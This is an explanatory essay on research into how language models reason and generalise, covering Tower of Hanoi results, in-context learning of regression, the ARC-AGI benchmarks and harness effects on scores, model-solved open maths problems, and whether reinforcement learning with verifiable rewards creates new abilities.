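A model's success rate can collapse as the Tower of Hanoi gets larger even if its accuracy per move stays the same, so a collapse alone doesn't show that the model has stopped understanding the puzzle. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. But accumulated errors can't explain every result. One model almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, yet failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The number of moves is evidently a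 poor measure of difficulty. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses.

Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), raised two objections to the tests. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, since a boat for three cannot carry six or more pairs across under the rules. Complete answers for the largest towers also exceeded the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens, against a limit of 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked models for a program that prints the moves, they could write it.

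The objection about unsolvable puzzles invalidates the results on those puzzles. The objection about output limits is only partly right, because accuracy had already collapsed at ten disks, where a full list of moves would have fitted within the limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still struggled at around eight disks even when they could work in smaller stages, but they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions.

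Later in 2025, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Without error correction, even a 50% chance of success would require an error rate below one in 1.5 million moves. Each model call handled one move and received only the current position and the information needed for that move, and the researchers used voting to remove errors. They also supplied the method and divided the task into steps, so the result shows that models can carry out a long procedure reliably but doesn't show that they can discover one.

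In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) let the model learn how to divide up the work. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees and which tools it can use. Their harness keeps the long text outside the model, which writes code to cut the text into pieces and send each piece to a fresh model call. They trained this system with reinforcement learning on short tasks only, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer.

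With the harness, the model's scores on long tasks closely followed its training scores. Without it, the same model often scored higher in training but improved less on long tasks. A harness that could run code but not make fresh model calls also did well when a program could solve the task, but struggled when the model had to read and judge many pieces of text. The full system extends to longer inputs largely because a program's loop can run 64 times as many iterations, while each model call still gets a short piece of text like those the model already handles well.

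## Can a trained model take on new kinds of task without retraining?

A harness can cut a long problem into short ones that a model already handles well, but this works only if the model can already identify the kind of task. People often expect a model to work out a new task from examples. Someone might paste in ten customer complaints, each followed by the name of the department that dealt with it, then add an eleventh and expect the model to name the right department. No training text described this company's departments, and the model's weights don't change while it answers. When a model improves at a task using only the examples or feedback in its input, researchers call it in-context learning.

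### Regression inside a prompt

Large language models have read so much that it is hard to be sure a task is new to them. The experiments in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) avoid this problem by training transformers from scratch on invented tasks. In the simplest experiment, each task is a linear rule with 20 hidden weights:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

For every prompt, a program draws new random weights, which define a rule, and applies them to random inputs to compute the answers. The prompt lists several inputs with their answers, then one more input, called the query, whose answer the network has to predict. Training lowers the squared error of these predictions. For the test, the program draws new weights. Since the weights can take any value, a test rule practically never matches a training rule, so remembering old rules doesn't help.

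The best possible method for this problem is least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. If several choices fit perfectly, it takes the one with the smallest norm. With no examples, the best guess is zero and the expected squared error is 20. Each example removes one of the 20 unknowns, so the expected error falls to 10 after ten examples and to zero after twenty. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) notes that the trained transformer does about as well as least squares. Training must have given it a procedure for estimating a rule from examples.

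### Does the network run gradient descent internally?

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the procedure is gradient descent. On their account, the network runs a small version of its own training method inside its activations, adjusting an estimate of the hidden rule without changing its weights.

A little algebra shows why this is plausible. Suppose the estimated weights w start at zero and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the examples. One step of gradient descent with step size η gives

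w = η · Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction for the query is therefore

η · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query)

The dot product xᵢ · x_query multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the results, so it measures how well an example's input matches the query. Attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, can compare the query with every example in this way and add up the examples' answers, weighted by the match. A second layer can subtract the current predictions from the examples' answers and take another step on the remaining errors.

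For example, let the hidden rule be y = 3x₁ − x₂. The prompt gives (1, 0) → 3 and (1, 1) → 2, and the query is (2, 1), whose correct answer is 5. The dot products of the two example inputs with the query are 2 and 3. With η = 0.5, the first step gives a prediction of 0.5 · (3 · 2 + 2 · 3) = 6. The second and third steps give 4.25 and 4.875, and later steps approach 5.

Von Oswald and colleagues set a transformer's weights by hand to perform this calculation, then found that simple transformers trained on regression behaved almost identically. These transformers used linear attention, which leaves out the rescaling that ordinary attention applies to the matches.

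One step of gradient descent can't fully explain how transformers solve the 20-weight problem. It amounts to averaging the products yᵢxᵢ, a simple method that does worse than least squares in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. Transformers can also implement other procedures. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer with linear attention that implements the exact least-squares formula for a simple regression problem, although the formula requires division, which is awkward for linear attention. Its survey of earlier work includes constructions for several other standard methods.

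These constructions show what a transformer could compute, but a trained one may compute something else. Different procedures also give nearly the same predictions once they have enough steps or examples, so researchers can't identify a network's procedure from its outputs alone. They would have to intervene on the network's internals, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition.

There are further objections to extending the claim to language models:

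- The regression networks trained on nothing but lists of examples from a single rule. Such lists are a small part of the text that language models learn from.
- A gradient step on the total loss is the same whatever the order of the examples, because it is a sum. Language models often change their answers when somebody reorders the examples. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi raised this objection in 2023. It doesn't exclude a version of gradient descent that handles the examples one at a time.
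- Examples may merely remind a model of a task it already knows. Given "dog → chien, cat → chat, horse →", it only has to recognise that the task is translation into French.

The gradient-descent account of in-context learning is well supported for small transformers trained on regression, but it is still a conjecture for language models. In-context learning doesn't depend on that account being correct, since a model can learn from its input by some other procedure.

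### How many training tasks are enough?

The regression network had an unlimited supply of training rules. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues instead drew every training prompt from a fixed list of rules. They varied the length of the list and kept the number of prompts at 128 million. With a list of 64 rules, each rule appeared in about two million prompts.

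A network can reach a low loss on such a list in two ways. It can memorise the rules, check which of them fit the examples in the prompt, and predict with a blend of the best ones. Or it can estimate the weights afresh for each prompt using ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Suppose the list contains only y = 2x and y = −x, and a prompt gives examples from y = 5x. The memorising strategy will predict about 2x, because that is the closest rule on the list. Ridge regression will get close to 5x after a few examples.

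When trained on up to about 64 rules, the networks behaved like the memorising strategy, doing nearly as well as possible on those rules but failing on new ones. With enough rules, they switched and could solve new ones too. In small transformers, the switch came at about 2,900 rules, beyond which they learned much like a network trained on an unlimited supply. Training them four times as long made little difference to these learning curves, so too little training alone doesn't explain the switch.

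This experiment shows unusually clearly that in-context learning does not go beyond the loss in any strong sense when the supply of rules is unlimited. Each new rule is then another example from the same source, and the model minimises the population risk by estimating that rule's weights from the prompt. The loss over many tasks therefore directly rewards learning from the prompt.

If the list is fixed, the memorising strategy has the lowest possible population risk, because the source will never produce a rule that isn't on the list. A network that solves new rules must therefore have a higher loss than the minimum. Raventós and colleagues stress that their networks' ability to handle new tasks depends on this deviation. Something other than the loss must favour the general procedure, and the obvious candidate is an inductive bias towards one short method over a table of thousands of rules.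 The circle method for modular addition also replaced a table, but it gave the same training answers as the table, whereas here the general method has a slightly higher loss.

The spread of the training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies transformers trained on rules from only part of the space of possible rules, such as rules whose weights all point in roughly the same direction. Transformers trained on many similar rules can learn a specialised procedure that works for new rules from the same region but fails elsewhere. When the training rules covered a wide enough region, the transformers learned a procedure that worked across the whole space.

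All these tests use linear rules. A network that had learned least squares would fail on y = x². Given the examples −1 → 1, 0 → 0 and 1 → 1, the best line through the origin is flat, so the network would predict 0 for x = 2, where the right answer is 4. Transformers can learn other families of functions in context if they train on them, but training on one family doesn't necessarily let them handle another. Whether a task counts as new therefore depends on which family the training covered, and outsiders rarely know this for large language models.

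### Skill and the experience it costs

To address this difficulty, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it can handle less familiar tasks with less built-in knowledge and experience. If one program needs 50 games to reach a certain standard at Go and another needs 50 million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

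He gives little credit to skill alone because developers can achieve it by collecting more training data. With enough data for one task, almost every test case is close to a training case, and a high score may reflect the effort of collecting the data more than any ability to generalise. Skill alone may be enough for a hospital that needs a program to read X-rays correctly, however many X-rays it took to train, but only until the hospital buys another scanner, whose images may differ from the training data.

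It is also unclear what to count as experience. People come to a new puzzle with years of life and the results of a long evolution, and anyone comparing them with a machine has to decide how much of this to count.

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule is different for each puzzle. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, scored about 20% with brute-force search over programs. In the 2024 competition, teams reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights for each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) also reports competitive results from networks with just 7 million parameters and no pretraining. These methods come close to meeting Chollet's definition, but they involve retraining.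 The reasoning models that later did well kept their weights fixed and worked through each puzzle in writing.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now thinks developers have trained models on so many similar puzzles that high scores no longer require much adaptation. One clue is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, calling the number 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", although its prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

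### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's replacement, a collection of small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players get no explanation of what the keys do or how to win, and a model is told in its prompt only that it is playing a game and should try to win. The first level is easy enough to teach the basic idea, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones. In one maze game, the player has to find out how to deal with guards and moving patrols.

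The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

The score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in a strong but typical human solution and a is the number the model used. If h is 10 and the model takes 100 actions, it scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight, so in a five-level game, a model that matches the human on level 1 and then gets stuck scores about 7%.

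The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two of ten testers completed each game, so it isn't an average score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score on the easier public games at 48%.

The foundation published these scores on a set of 55 games that it keeps from the public:

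| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, as rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The last two scores come from the same model with the same weights. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness passes on only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the record when it grows too long.

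OpenAI had already complained in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, dropped the oldest moves. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out the game again from its brief notes on every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the complaint is reasonable because in-context learning depends on what is in the input, and a harness that deletes the model's conclusions removes much of what it has learned.

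The Standard harness is still the better choice for comparing models from different companies, since they all play under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. Astra also scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", TNW notes, so a good memory helped more than extra reasoning on this benchmark.

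Harnesses can also bring in people's knowledge of the games. When the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims nearly full marks for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness, compared with its official score of 30.16%. The higher figure is the vendor's own and doesn't separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

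Astra's play gives some idea of how it learned. It wrote compact notes for itself on the rules, positions and planned moves, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for the game with guards, added combat rules and a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Astra's use of code is a good example of what Wang and colleagues recommend, which is that a fixed model should use tools for exact calculations instead of holding every such ability in its weights. The human testers had no such tools, so Astra's results with code aren't comparable with theirs.

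In the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. This was surprising because the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. However, the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. The score also doesn't account for the text Astra processed before it started playing, which Chollet's definition would count as experience.

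### What if the model had practised on similar games?

A developer could generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The benchmark's private games would then be new examples of a familiar kind of task, much like new linear rules for a network that has trained on thousands of others. The model might have learned a general method for such games, but its score would no longer show that it can take on an unfamiliar kind of task.

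The foundation tries to prevent this. It designed the private games to differ from the 25 public ones, and its official scores are meant for systems that nobody has specially prepared. But it can't inspect a company's training data, and it can't tell from a score whether a model has practised. It can't tell from efficient play either, because practice on similar games would also make a model efficient.

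In the foundation's test of specially built harnesses, strategies tuned to three games didn't reliably carry over to others, which offers some reassurance. The test is weaker evidence about training on a very wide range of games. The foundation describes Astra's result as progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real-world situations.

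### Problems nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematical problems are also useful evidence, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody knew. Unlike the games, they test how far a model can go within a familiar kind of task, since current models get a lot of practice at mathematics, including proving theorems, through RLVR.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on Erdős problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest from the 652 still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that allows a program to check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

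A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Astra disproved one statement by finding a counterexample, for $218, and proved another for $247. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, it solved five problems in total, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. It solved one of the five in all six attempts, and two others in only one of three attempts each.

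Epoch chose the problems in advance and published the failures, which companies seldom do when they announce results. The low score may still understate Astra's mathematical ability, since a proof that people would accept can be very hard to write in Lean. For one earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite.

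OpenAI's own evidence is much larger and harder to judge. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and that most results came from one fixed procedure, averaging about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers roughly one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a published result. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI left out results it considered less significant, or lower, because some of the proofs may be wrong.

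OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations. The small share of withdrawals is weak evidence that the rest are correct, because experts can need months or years to check a major proof.

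Many of the results come with Lean proofs and deserve more confidence, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. The rest depend on human review. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that mathematicians had not confirmed some claims about famous problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, and that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

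Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of its 68 problems had solutions from one source or another by October 29, many of them from OpenAI's release. All 68 had been open in August, so even if a few of these solutions fail on closer inspection, memorised answers can't explain the rest.

A model can solve an open problem by combining methods from its training data. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing open problems. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. This doesn't make the proofs wrong, and human mathematicians build on each other's ideas all the time. But it does mean that a correct proof is better evidence of skilful recombination than of invention. To tell the two apart, mathematicians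 have to trace where a proof's ideas came from, which a proof checker can't do.

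## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or select existing ones?

Whether a proof counts as recombination or invention depends partly on what the model could do before its last stage of training. Much of current models' skill at mathematics comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some researchers think RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce the best answers it could already give. Others report that it builds skills missing from the base model (the model before RLVR).

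### How RLVR works

In a common version, called GRPO, each round of training goes as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts, often eight, at a problem with a known answer.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward for that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.
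4. Training adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58.

If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average of zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem in that round. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is most likely to happen with the hardest problems. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails all eight 92% of the time. With a 0.01% chance, it fails all eight 99.9% of the time.

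RLVR might still enable a model to solve such a problem. The same weights produce the answers to every problem, so practice on problems that the model sometimes solves may raise its chances on one that it has never solved.

### What pass@k measures

To find out what a model can do at all, researchers give it many attempts and measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

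pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's single-try success rate is p = 1%, its chance of succeeding at least once in k = 256 tries (pass@256) is already about 92%. Training could raise the single-try rate to 90%, which users would notice at once, but pass@256 would rise only to nearly 100%.

Pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises when both are averaged over many problems. Suppose a model solves half of a test's problems 20% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. If training changes these rates to 60% and 0.1%, pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 30%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%. The coverage principle describes the same trade-off for pretraining.

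### The case that RLVR only selects

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in almost all their experiments. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts per problem.

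In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The same pattern held for individual problems. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven.

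The team also measured the perplexity of the trained model's answers under the base model, which is lower when the base model assigns their tokens higher probability. It was low, similar to that of answers the base model tends to write itself. But the test covered only two problems, and perplexity is an average that can hide a few decisive steps. If a 1,000-token solution contains five tokens to which the base model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, they raise its perplexity by about 3.5% but make the whole solution around 10¹⁵ times less likely.

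Distillation trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Unlike the RLVR-trained models, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at both small and large k. The base model could therefore learn more than it had learned from RLVR.

### Lucky guesses, short training and narrow tasks

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues knew of this problem and read the reasoning behind rare successes. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they found at least one correct derivation for 24 of 25 problems among the hardest that the base model solved. On AIME, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found one for five of six, excluding one unclear case. The programming results followed the same pattern, and passing a full set of program tests by luck is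 nearly impossible. Guessing probably inflates some scores, but it doesn't explain the crossover.

A correct derivation is still imperfect evidence of how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut models' reasoning short at various points and measured how much their answers changed. On 19 of 40 tasks, the answers of a model with 3 billion parameters came to depend less on its written reasoning during RLVR, so we can't always tell from that reasoning which abilities the training changed.

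A second objection is that 450 steps may be too few for new strategies to appear. In the experiment above, pass@256 was falling, so more of the same training would probably not have helped, but different training might have. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning uncovered strategies that base models did not find even with extensive sampling.

The tasks may also have left little room for new abilities to appear. Pretraining text contains a lot of mathematics and code, and the Qwen2.5-7B base model already reached 96.2% at pass@256 on MATH500, another standard set of problems. A test like that can hardly detect whether RLVR has made more problems solvable.

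### A curriculum with a little help

Cai and colleagues tried to bring problems out of the dead zone. In each of three rounds, they gave the current model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how soon it succeeded. They picked 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, ten of them unsolved, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to them. Then they ran ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that suited the model's new level.

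Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models across five models and three mathematics tests, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models did not solve 538 problems in 256 attempts each, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these.

Some of those 226 problems may have been solved by luck, since a problem that a model solves on average once in 300 attempts has a 57% chance of being solved at least once in 256. The total number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, so 38 previously solved problems must have become unsolved. The average for plain RLVR also obscures large differences between models. Plain RLVR raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by about 15 for Llama 3.1 8B. Any general claim about how RLVR affects a base model's limits has to allow for this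 variation.

The bigger difficulty is that the experiment also used solutions written by a teacher. There were few of them, but they targeted exactly the problems where reward gave the model nothing to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show what reward alone can do.

### Learning to combine known functions

Tests on invented skills avoid some of these problems. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) defined a skill as predicting what a function does to a string of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter, applying f and then g turns "cat" into "tacc". Once a model knew the individual functions, reinforcement learning taught it to handle combinations it had not seen, including combinations of more functions than it had practised with. This ability to combine functions also carried over to a different task for which the model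 had learned only the separate parts.

Other experiments on combining skills had mixed results. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that required two skills together. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If a model had first seen worked two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part on its own.

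A rough calculation suggests why starting on short chains matters so much. Suppose a model gets each step right 20% of the time. It then completes a two-step chain in 4% of attempts, so a group of eight attempts has a 28% chance of containing at least one success. It completes a five-step chain in only 0.03% of attempts, so about one group in 400 contains a success, which gives the model almost no signal to learn from.

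*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) observed this directly with string functions like those of Yuan and colleagues. On chains of five operations, the model never sampled a correct answer during reinforcement learning, even with twice the budget. After a short round of supervised training on composed examples, the model improved steadily with reinforcement learning, although only 77% of the labels in those examples were correct. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked mathematics problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% when reinforcement learning used single problems.

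How well models learn a combination depends on its structure as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved games with more numbers and with unfamiliar arrangements of operations. They mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) first, and remained unreliable on ones that nest to the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

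These results support the claim that reward can teach models to combine skills, but the language models tested had already read a lot of text in which people do this. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that it is hard to tell whether such a model learned to combine skills or only got better at a pattern from pretraining. They therefore built a model and controlled all of its pretraining.

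### Watching new strategies form

Their July 2026 study uses an invented grammar with 20 symbols. Each symbol can expand into one or more short strings, and each string contracts back into exactly one symbol. For example, a might expand into bc, c into ae and b into dff. They first trained a small transformer from scratch on random sequences of single expansions and contractions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on a new task, contracting a long string to a target symbol. The reward was 1 for reaching the target in the right format and 0 otherwise.

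Answers were limited to 256 tokens. On the harder problems, a solution made of single contractions didn't fit, so the model needed a valid shortcut. One kind, a "macro", merges successive steps, such as rewriting bae directly as a, skipping the intermediate bc. Another handles independent parts at once, such as rewriting dffae as bc. Neither kind occurred in pretraining.

The base model had 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per difficulty level. It solved 10 of the 16 problems at the easiest level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third, and none at the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

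Since the grammar was known, the team could check every step and see how this happened. At first the model only got better at single contractions. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered single contractions by about round 12,500. By the end, most of the macros the model used were ones it had found earlier in training.

Reinforcement learning also beat rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate only its own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then levelled off. The model it trained also produced many shortcuts, but most broke the rules of the grammar. The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so an answer with an invalid step could still count as successful.

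GRPO filters out invalid steps better than rejection fine-tuning because it also learns from failures. Suppose four of 16 attempts at a problem succeed, and the same invalid step appears in one of the successes and six of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning copies the step along with the rest of the successful answer. GRPO makes the step less likely overall, because it appears in 25% of the successes but 50% of the failures.

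Pretraining still mattered. When the team varied how often contractions followed one another in the pretraining data, models trained on few such runs never reliably developed macros. Adding more contractions without the runs didn't help. The base model needed some training on consecutive reductions before reinforcement learning could compress them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model. Supervised training first showed it how to simplify logic circuits, written in made-up symbols, by removing only one gate at a time. They then tested it on four levels of 40 circuits each, all too long for that method, and it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the four levels within 16 attempts, and every solution used at least one valid macro. It also applied one macro that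 training had never required to 7 of 9 suitable circuits, so it hadn't just memorised rewarded strings.

This is the best evidence so far that reward alone can produce a strategy missing from the training data. But the result depends heavily on the length limit. The base model could already perform every step, and might have solved more of the hard problems with a longer limit. In training it learned to compress a procedure, which is a real gain but a narrower one than discovering how to solve a problem whose steps were new to it.

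### Where the gain sits in an answer

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) investigated which of a trained model's token choices produce its improvement. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO on 120 AIME problems. As each answer was generated, both models predicted the next token from the same text so far. When their most likely tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's. Otherwise, the base model chose the token. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens.

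| Who writes the answer | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |
| Base model, starting with the word "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same start, with the base model's own favourite token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
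| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. The trained model always opened with "Alright", and this word alone recovered 35% of the gain. Words such as "Wait", which often mark the point where a model starts to check its work, made results worse when a rule inserted them. The gain seems to depend on choosing the right word at the right moment. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the changes were ordinary differences of wording.

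The study also counts against the simplest version of the selection view, in which RLVR only makes a model's most likely answers more likely. The team tried to produce this effect without training by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's probabilities. This helped a little on the easier MATH500 problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME. However, the sampling method worked poorly for long answers, so a better one might help more.

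With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the base model had caught up, as Yue and colleagues had also found. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead was statistically significant over the trained model but fell just short of significance over the base model. So the trained model had learned useful choices that did not show up in its own pass@256, perhaps because its answers had become less varied. Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't prove that RLVR creates reasoning the base model could not produce.

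The phrase "a few decisions" in the study's subtitle could mislead, because the mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, and 4% of that is about 250 tokens per answer. Many of those tokens probably make no difference, but nobody has identified a short list of the ones that do.

### Three meanings of "new"

Much of the disagreement comes from different standards for calling an ability new.

| "New" means | What would show it | Results that fit |
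|---|---|---|
| Absent from the base model | The base model could not produce the solution in any number of attempts | None of these experiments |
| Too rare to sample | The base model fails within a stated number of attempts and the trained model succeeds | Liu and colleagues; the hardest levels of Abdulsalam and colleagues; Cai and colleagues, with a teacher's help |
| A new combination of known parts | The model knows the parts and learns to combine them in ways it has not practised | Yuan and colleagues; Park and colleagues; Abdulsalam and colleagues |

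The first standard is too strict to be useful. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so it could in principle write any solution by chance. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on practical numbers of attempts.

Their claim is therefore about how rarely a model solves a problem, and its truth depends on the number of attempts chosen. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will probably fail in 256 and almost certainly succeed in 10,000. By this standard, their results are good evidence that ordinary RLVR on mathematics and code mostly made models more reliable at problems they could already solve in some attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites a similar finding by Qin and colleagues, whose models mainly got better at carrying out solutions they had already learned, while weak planning limited them on unfamiliar problems.

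A new combination can meet the third standard even if the base model would eventually have produced it by chance. People usually talk about skills this way. A student who knows the rules of algebra and learns to complete the square has learned something new, even though each step was already familiar.

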